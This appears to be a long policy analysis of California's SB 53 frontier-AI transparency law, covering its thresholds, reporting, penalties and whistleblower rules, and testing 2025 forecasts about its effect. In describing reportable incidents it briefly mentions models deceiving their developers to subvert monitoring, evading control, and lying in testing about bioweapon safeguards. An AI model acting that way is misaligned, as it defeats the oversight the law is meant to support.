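# California's SB 53 and the prediction that it would be toothless

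## What SB 53 requires and who enforces it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing such risk, follow that plan, and report a few kinds of serious incident to the state. It does not set a safety standard that the plan must meet. Laws like this, which require developers to disclose what they do about risk but let them decide what to do, are called transparency-only laws here. This feature led to opposite forecasts in 2025. Some people expected SB 53 only to write existing company practice into law, while others expected it to open the way to stronger rules.

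One state's law can matter this much because so many AI companies are in California. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) said at the signing that the state has 32 of the world's top 50.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was the second attempt by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, to regulate advanced AI models. His first bill, SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024 and was much more demanding. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some fine-tuned versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to make sure it could be fully shut down and write a safety protocol that met a duty of reasonable care. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical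 harm", which meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or from conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations.

SB 1047 also had heavier penalties. The Attorney General could have sued for damages, punitive damages and injunctions. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

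Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reprints at length, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. He did not dispute the bill's aim, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a California-only rule might well be warranted if it rested on evidence. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the companies now faced no binding restrictions and that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". SB 53 addresses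 half of this complaint by making a company's commitments enforceable, but the company still chooses what they are.

On the day of the veto, Newsom enlisted three experts to help design something better: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17, 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill and offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". It wanted companies to publish more about their models, employees to be protected when they report danger, and the state to collect reports of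 harm after release. It also wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims and legal safe harbors for outside researchers who test models.

SB 53 includes publication requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but no safe harbors. A requirement for outside audits from 2030 was dropped before passage, leaving only a duty to describe independent checks. The Assembly committee called the resulting bill "very light-touch". The Senate gave final approval 29 to 8 on September 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

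### Which developers the law covers

A developer's duties depend on two numbers, the first of which is the computing power used to train its models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it. (The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure.) Outsiders can seldom verify the total for a given model, and people have since disputed which models cross the threshold. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer.

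The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the law's burden falls on this group. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short factual report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid making false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules, but it does not need a safety plan.

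Nearly every duty also depends on the term "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

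- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The law therefore does not cover harms such as small-scale fraud, bias or chatbots' effects on their users' mental health unless they meet the definition's threshold for harm and arise in one of the ways it lists.

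### The framework and the duty to follow it

The central document is the frontier AI framework, the safety plan that each large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website. It has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
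- applying mitigations on the strength of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs fresh disclosures;
- securing the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering (weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs);
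- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing itself internally so that all this happens;
- managing the risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The list is long, but it only names topics to cover. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. On that reading, a company could cover the topic of outside assessors by writing that it seldom uses them.

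The framework has legal force because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Before 2026, a company that departed from its voluntary safety policy risked embarrassment. The new duty gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A prosecutor can more easily prove that a company broke a promise to run a named test before every release than a promise to "consider appropriate evaluations", so a cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguer wording. How far companies have written their frameworks that way is an empirical question.

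A company may also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change can therefore take effect up to a month before the public sees it. No state body has to approve the change, and nothing in the text stops a company from replacing a strict commitment with a looser one.

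SB 53 also leaves the decision to release a model to its developer. No California agency approves frontier models under the law, and the law doesn't set a level of risk above which a developer must hold a model back. It doesn't specify tests that developers must run or require outside audits, and it leaves out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Under SB 53, a company could find a serious catastrophic risk, publish a summary of the finding and release the model anyway, if its own framework allowed it. The legislators seem to have known what they were leaving out, since they declared in the act's opening findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

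### Transparency reports and internal-use summaries

A transparency report describes how a company applied the general method in its framework to one model. Every frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to fulfill its framework for that model.

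Most leading companies already published documents similar to the transparency report, usually called system cards or model cards, and SB 53 lets such a card serve as the report if it contains the required items. According to the committee's analysis, existing cards varied widely in depth between developers. SB 53 specifies which subjects they must all cover but sets almost no minimum level of detail.

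Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A model that a company uses only internally, for instance to write code or do research, therefore requires no transparency report. But a large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency, a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. The duty covers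 only assessments that exist, so how much the state learns depends on how much assessing the company's framework commits it to.

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* notes that developers in the European Union disclose their safety plans to an agency and not to the public, whereas the plans they disclose in California are public but less detailed.

### Critical safety incidents

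A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. Under the committee's analysis, the developer must still send Cal OES the 15-day report after giving the 24-hour notice. Members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

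Everything then depends on what counts as an incident, and the California Legislature allowed exactly four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialized.
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
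4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Weight theft and loss of control are reportable only if somebody is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft would not be reportable until it led to an injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control if the only damage was to data and money. The second kind of incident does cover property damage, but on its natural reading only when the harm reaches the scale that defines a catastrophic risk, which is more than $1 billion in damage or more than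 50 casualties.

Only deception of the developer can be reportable before any harm has occurred. Wiener's office gave the example of an AI system that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards against helping to build a bioweapon are working. The law exempts evaluations designed to provoke deception, but not testing in general. Deception is reportable only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk," a condition that leaves a lot of room for judgment. The developer makes that judgment first, before anyone outside knows about the deception.

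SB 1047 would have required reporting at a much earlier stage, even without injury or damage. A report would have been due within 72 hours of any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm by certain means, including the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested.

### Whistleblowers

Because so much depends on facts that only insiders have, the law also protects some of the insiders. A frontier developer may not stop a "covered employee" from disclosing certain information, or retaliate for the disclosure. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and other covered employees with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities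 pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which in practice means safety and security staff. For this purpose the Legislature used a slightly wider definition of an incident, which also covers models below the compute threshold and weight thefts that cause only property loss. The wider definition does not expand the developer's duty to report. California's general whistleblower statute still applies to everyone else.

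Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues, and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

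### Penalties and who can seek them

These employment cases are the only private suits for which SB 53 provides. For everything else the California Legislature gave enforcement to the Attorney General alone, by way of a civil action for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer is liable to such a penalty if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document;
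- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that ignores its reporting duties breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt only if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. This rule may apply more broadly than the law's other requirements, because it covers whatever a company says on these subjects, not just the documents that SB 53 requires.

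A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The total could be higher because the penalty applies per violation, but the statute doesn't say how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a month of non-compliance is one violation or thirty. The penalty section also doesn't mention injunctions, which SB 1047 would have allowed, though SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI models, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener stressed when the bill was awaiting signature. If a model contributes to a disaster, the state can use SB 53 to penalize the developer for failing to file a report or breaking a promise, but victims have to rely on laws that existed before it.

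Cal OES receives the reports but cannot fine anyone. It may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of California's if it finds the federal rule at least substantially equivalent. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides rules on the same subject that California cities and counties adopted in 2025 or later.

### What stays confidential, and what the state must report

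Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and covered employees' whistleblower reports to the state are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which gives the public a right to obtain government documents. Cal OES must also limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The Attorney General and Cal OES may share incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

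The public will learn about this confidential half of the system mainly from state reports, the first of which are due on January 1, 2027.

| Subject | Who prepares it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, anonymized and aggregated | Cal OES | Yearly, from January 1, 2027 | Legislature and Governor |
| Whistleblower reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, anonymized and aggregated | Attorney General | Yearly, from January 1, 2027 | Legislature and Governor |
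| Whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | Department of Technology | By January 1, 2027, then yearly | Legislature |
| A plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research | Government Operations Agency | By January 1, 2027, if the state funds the work | Legislature |

None of these reports has to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn even how many the companies have sent. The Department of Technology's report is meant to keep the law current, since models may become dangerous with less computing power, but the department can only recommend changes. Only the Legislature can change the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, by passing a new law.

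## Predictions in 2025 that the law would change little

Most of the people who doubted in 2025 that SB 53 would change much wanted a stronger law, and some supported the bill anyway. In early September, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described its enforcement as more "trust" than "verify". On the day of the signing, KQED ran the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. That same week, Jason Winshell reported in the San Francisco Public Press that lawmakers had weakened key provisions and left what critics called loopholes. On October 2, Tech Brew's *What California's landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025) reported that Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected no huge change from the law.

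None of them made a forecast with a date and a number attached. Their objections do amount to four claims that the record of 2026 can support or contradict:

- (a) The frameworks that companies publish will mostly restate the voluntary safety policies they already had.
- (b) The duty to report critical safety incidents will almost never apply.
- (c) The penalties are too small, or the state is too unlikely to seek them, to affect what companies do.
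- (d) The whistleblower protections cover too few people to bring important facts out.

### What lawmakers cut before passage

Many of these doubts go back to the bill's last weeks in the Legislature. Winshell dated its strongest version to July 2025. The Assembly's appropriations committee weakened it on August 29, and amendments on September 5, a week before the Assembly voted, changed dozens more lines. The table below draws on Winshell's account, a list of changes by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum guide to the stronger text.

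| Provision | Before the cuts | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers | Employees with responsibility for critical safety risks |
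| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summary to Cal OES |
| Power to adjust which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

The cuts matter more together than separately. According to the *SB 53 FAQs*, the Attorney General was to learn of violations through yearly reports from outside auditors, incident reports from the companies, and tips from insiders. The audits were not due to start for some time. In an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. But only the audits did not depend on a company or its staff deciding to come forward. Legislators removed them, then narrowed the other two channels.

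The tenfold cut in the maximum penalty was less drastic than it sounds, because it mostly benefits the worst offenders. In the earlier text, fines started at $10,000 for a minor infraction, and the $10 million maximum applied to repeated, knowing violations that caused a catastrophic risk. The signed law caps all fines at $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. One amendment, on September 5, widened the law by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener in a hearing where the figure of 100 came from.

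It is unclear who asked for the cuts. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told Winshell that they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group. Wiener said on September 17 that he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to say who had proposed which edits.

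A year earlier, David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised California lawmakers, had told a US Senate hearing to expect something similar. In his experience, industry lobbyists arrived "at the 11th hour" and turned well-meant language into "something that is meaningless". The timing of the SB 53 amendments fits his description, but it doesn't show who was behind them.

### Claim (a): the frameworks will restate existing policies

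The plainest statements that SB 53 would change little came from its backers, who considered this a point in its favor. Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said that it "codifies voluntary commitments" the largest developers had already made. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its endorsement that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices. In TechCrunch's *California's new AI safety law*, Adam Billen of Encode AI said that companies were "already doing the stuff that we ask them to do".

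Transformer also concluded, in a less positive tone, that the law would change little. Most of the few companies affected already shared safety policies and model cards, though inconsistently. Most frontier companies, but not Meta, had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to writing such documents but not to publishing them in full.

A company in this position can comply with little work. It checks its voluntary policy against the ten topics in the statute, adds a paragraph where one is missing and publishes the result on its website. Any further promise gives the Attorney General one more thing to enforce and brings the company no benefit under SB 53. Unless the company has its own reasons to promise more, its lawyers will probably advise it to stop once it has covered the ten topics.

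Supporters mostly accepted this but argued that a restated policy would still matter, because companies would now have to follow it. Anthropic made this argument most fully in its letter to the Legislature, which warned that without a law, competition could push the developers of ever more capable models to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Billen thought that some had already started to "skimp". The law would also bind companies that had done less than their competitors. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran 2025) gave Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, as an example. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly argued that SB 53 writes into law what companies already claim to do, but puts them all on the same footing.

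Comparing the new frameworks with the old policies therefore settles only part of the dispute. If the texts match, claim (a) is right about the documents. Anthropic's argument is about what companies would have done without the law, which nobody can observe. The closest evidence is whether companies with thin policies wrote better ones and whether companies with strict policies kept them. SB 53 does little to stop a company from loosening a strict policy, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

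### Claim (b): the duty to report incidents will almost never apply

Nobody seems to have made this claim so bluntly in 2025. It is an inference from the September 5 amendments, which left three of the four kinds of critical safety incident reportable only after harm has occurred. Winshell summarized the new rule on stolen weights as "no harm, no need to report".

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's co-sponsors, explained to him why a theft of model weights is dangerous even before anyone is hurt. Developers train refusals of dangerous requests into their models, but someone with full control of the weights can "train those away". Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to civilization, called the theft of weights "a huge, huge red flag" because it may later cause injuries. If the state learns of a theft only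 after people are hurt, it is too late to prevent those injuries.

Reports of theft are even less likely because a thief would run the stolen model on other computers, out of its developer's sight. If an attack followed months later, the developer might be unable to connect it to the theft, and the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Some thefts that did lead to injury would therefore probably also go unreported, without anyone breaking the law.

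California's legislators had an alternative in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). The version that the New York Legislature had already passed required events such as the theft or escape of a model to be reported within 72 hours if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had yet been hurt.

The supporters' best reply is that the remaining category, a model that deceives its own developer, requires no injury. The Assembly committee wrote that the reporting system was meant to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". That description fits the deception category fairly well but not the other three. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected in a joint letter that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days.

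A low number of reports would not by itself prove claim (b). A law about catastrophes should produce few reports in a year without one, and a duty that rarely applies might still be the right one. Counting how many of the serious events that become public met the definition is more informative. If several alarming events fell outside it, the critics were right about the drafting. Outsiders have little else to go on before 2027, because the reports are confidential.

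### Claim (c): the penalties are too small or too unlikely to matter

A fine deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Critics doubted that SB 53's fines were large enough or likely enough to be imposed. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay published on January 15, 2026, warned that $1 million "may prove trivial" beside the companies' revenues. It added that the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the penalty, has to weigh AI cases against consumer protection, antitrust, environmental and civil rights work.

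The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law can fine. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. A company with revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, and the maximum fine is 0.0025% of its annual revenue.

Comparing the fine with the cost of compliance may be more useful. Suppose a company of that size has promised to run a test before each release, and the test would delay a product by one day. If the product brings in 1% of the company's revenue, the delay postpones about $1.1 million of income, more than the maximum fine for skipping the test. If the company also thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of being caught and sued, the expected fine falls to $100,000. Under these assumptions, the fine alone would not persuade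 the company to wait.

Restoring the provisions lawmakers cut would have made little difference. The original maximum penalty of $10 million equals a little over two hours of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. Even the $30 million that New York's bill allowed for repeat offenses equals less than seven hours.

SB 53 does not say how courts should count violations, and their method could matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. If a court treated each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation, a company could owe up to $365 million for a year without a compliant framework. That is about 73% of annual revenue for the smallest covered company and 0.9% for one with $40 billion. The Attorney General would have to persuade the court to count violations this way and to impose the maximum for each one.

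Winshell's 2025 calculation of a $20,000 price per life is misleading. It divides the $1 million fine by the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the fine punishes a breach of SB 53's own duties, whether or not anyone dies. A company whose model contributed to a disaster could also face lawsuits under other laws, and SB 53 does not cap the damages in those lawsuits.

The employer groups, by contrast, called a fine of $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" in their joint letter and asked for at least 60 days to correct a mistake before any penalty. Tsalidis found California's law too weak in other respects, but she thought that even a low fine sends a message to companies that are "very transactional", and that they would have no reason to comply without a penalty.

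Other supporters pointed to consequences beyond the statute's own penalties. In IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, the lawyer Lily Li said that consumers could use a company's disclosures as evidence in suits over unfair or deceptive trade practices. Transformer expected published policies to help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development. A company may also fear for its reputation. If California accused it in court of breaking its own safety plan, its business customers and investors would presumably want an explanation, and losing one large contract could cost far more than $1 million.

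These replies answer the complaint that penalties are small better than the complaint that they are unlikely, since a private lawsuit or a scandal also requires someone to notice the breach. SB 53 provides for no audits, and according to Winshell it gives the state no authority to see passages that companies redact, which SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read. Claim (c) can be tested by whether the Attorney General acts and for how much money, and by whether a company visibly changes course because he might act.

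### Claim (d): the whistleblower protections are too narrow

Transformer wrote in early September that, with the audits gone, catching a company in a violation would "depend almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". The bill still protected contractors then, but the amendments of September 5 removed that protection and limited the new protections to safety and security staff. The Assembly committee noted that, as a result, outside auditors and red-teamers, who probe a model for dangerous behavior, have no protection under SB 53 if they are not employees.

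In December 2025 Winshell reported in the San Francisco Public Press that early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers from technology companies, called the law's narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local oversight group, said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

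They reason that people anywhere in a company may learn of a problem. A contractor who labels training data may see something that the safety team has missed, and Winshell reported that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. An engineer with a mixed role may not know whether the law covers the job, and someone who has to consult a lawyer before speaking is less likely to speak. People may also stay silent for fear of losing money. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2024 that employees there risked losing all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Winshell noted that SB 53 does not mention such arrangements.

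He overstated the law's limits when he wrote that employees are protected only if the problem they report has already led to injury or death, or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. The statute requires only reasonable cause to believe that a danger of catastrophe exists or that the company has violated SB 53, so an employee can be protected before anyone is hurt, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. When Winshell asked Wiener in November whether the law protected people who came forward before any harm, Wiener answered, "I think it would be before or after", which is closer to the text. The threshold is still high, because a danger to 20 people does not count as a catastrophic risk.

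Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI defended the compromise. Companies had told Wiener's team they feared for their trade secrets and public image, and Gandhi thought that very broad protection would lead more people to abuse it. The employer groups wanted no special rules, arguing that existing law already covered AI workers and that the new terms were too subjective.

Existing law also provides the strongest answer to claim (d). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* pointed out that California already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, which now includes violations of SB 53. Before 2026, a company that released a model without a test promised in its framework might have broken only its own policy, a gap that the governor's working group had identified. SB 53 makes such a release unlawful, so the older statute protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports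 it.

Contractors and some employees remain exposed. If the same engineer thinks the company is following its framework but the framework is dangerously weak, there may be no violation to report, and SB 53 protects reports of danger only from safety staff. Contractors fall outside SB 53's definition, and the older statute, as the Assembly committee describes it, protects employees. Claim (d) is therefore better founded for contractors than for a company's own staff.

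This claim is also the hardest of the four to check. A lack of public whistleblowers could mean that people were afraid to speak, that they spoke to the Attorney General in confidence, or that there was nothing to report. Evidence that insiders revealed important facts would count against the claim, especially if they relied on the new protections.

### Stanford's gap analysis

In January 2026, days after SB 53 took effect, Stanford Law School published two assessments of the law against the AI Life Cycle Core Principles, a checklist of 37 principles for overseeing AI. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, dated January 11, rated the law on ten of the principles, using a four-level scale. It rated security, transparency and cooperation "partial", safety, accountability, governance, reliability and human-centered design "vague", and data stewardship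 and explainability "absent". The law did not get the top rating on any of the ten. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, dated four days later, scored the law out of five on four principles. It gave the law 2 each for governance, safety and accountability and 1 for data stewardship, an average of 1.75.

The scores are a fair record of what California left out, but they are less useful for predicting the law's effects. Some of the missing items, such as rules on the origin of training data, have little to do with SB 53's purpose, and a low mark for omitting them does not indicate whether companies will behave differently.

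The essay also argues more generally that disclosure changes behavior only if somebody acts on what a company discloses, for example investors who withdraw their money or customers who leave. It contends that this often doesn't happen without performance standards and serious enforcement, citing as examples that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure can fail to prevent a disaster, but they don't show that it has no effect.

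The essay's list of SB 53's main obligations omits developers' duty to follow their own frameworks, the part of the law that goes furthest beyond disclosure. The essay also says that no existing model met the law's computing threshold, which would mean that SB 53 at first applied to no developer. But the *SB 53 FAQs* had already named OpenAI and xAI in 2025 as developers publicly known to have trained models above the threshold.

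Some supporters would have judged the law by what lawmakers learned from it, rather than by a checklist of safeguards. Woodside called transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy", meaning that they help lawmakers find out which harms are real before writing more specific rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) likewise presented SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency that produces evidence. On this view, the law could be useful even if company practice barely changed in its first year, provided it gave legislators facts they would not otherwise have had.

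## Predictions in 2025 that the law would lead to stronger rules

People who hoped that SB 53 would lead to stronger rules mostly agreed with the doubters that the law itself contained little. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, called it "a small step" in October 2025, but said it gave policymakers a foundation. *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (Kleinman, 2025), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the law, added that "more work remains", and predicted that states would keep legislating until strong federal standards existed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told Tech Policy Press that the law's "adaptability" would be essential as AI progressed.

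The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, was more guarded. In a podcast interview published on October 21, *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said that he had no specific plans for AI legislation in 2026, though he expected good work from his colleagues. He did predict "pretty good compliance" and enforcement by Attorney General Rob Bonta. In February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, he went further and predicted that requirements for outside audits could return under California's next governor, though he said it was too soon to judge the law (*Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027, so events in 2026 cannot refute this prediction, though an earlier move toward audits would support it.

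The hopeful forecasts can be put as four claims, which continue the list of the doubters' claims (a) to (d):

- (e) A safety promise that was once voluntary becomes enforceable, so breaking it has a price.
- (f) Companies that published little about safety, such as xAI, have to come up to the level of the others.
- (g) Later laws reuse SB 53's definitions, thresholds and offices.
- (h) Companies come to accept further rules, or even ask for them.

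### The case for disclosure first

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 made a milder bill politically necessary, but supporters also had a principled reason to start with disclosure. To write a safety standard for AI models, a regulator has to decide which dangers to test for, which tests detect them, what result is too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. In 2025 nobody had settled answers, and many of the people with the most relevant experience worked for the companies. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, noted that the field still had no agreed standards on dangerous behavior. A legislature that wrote detailed tests into law could easily have picked the wrong ones.

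Supporters expected disclosure to fill this gap in stages. Companies would publish how they test their models and what they find, and outside researchers would compare the methods and criticize the weak ones. Incident reports would show which safeguards fail in practice. Legislators could then require everyone to use the methods that work. Brookings described this as building the evidence base for future regulation. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critical paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggested a similar approach for the federal government, in which agencies could base their standards on the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments.

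All this depends on the reports containing useful information. Since SB 53 leaves the level of detail to the companies, they can describe their tests so differently that outsiders can't compare them. Legislators might learn the most from near misses, but developers seldom have to report them. Singer and Phillips-Robins, who thought well of the law, conceded that its high threshold for reporting incidents might make it harder for governments to deal with future harms. The Reason Foundation worried about the summaries of internal risk that companies send to Cal OES, because real warnings could go unnoticed among routine filings unless the agency analyzes the summaries and shares what it learns.

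Useless reports could also lead to stronger rules. The Reason Foundation warned that legislators might reach for "heavier tools" if the filings turned into formal checklists. A stricter law in a few years would therefore not prove that disclosure had worked as its supporters intended. Legislators citing something they had learned from the reports would be better evidence.

### Claim (e): breaking a promise will have a price

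Anthropic made this claim most clearly when it published its own framework, in a post that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates to December 19. Anthropic wrote that the law ensures companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models become more capable or competition intensifies.

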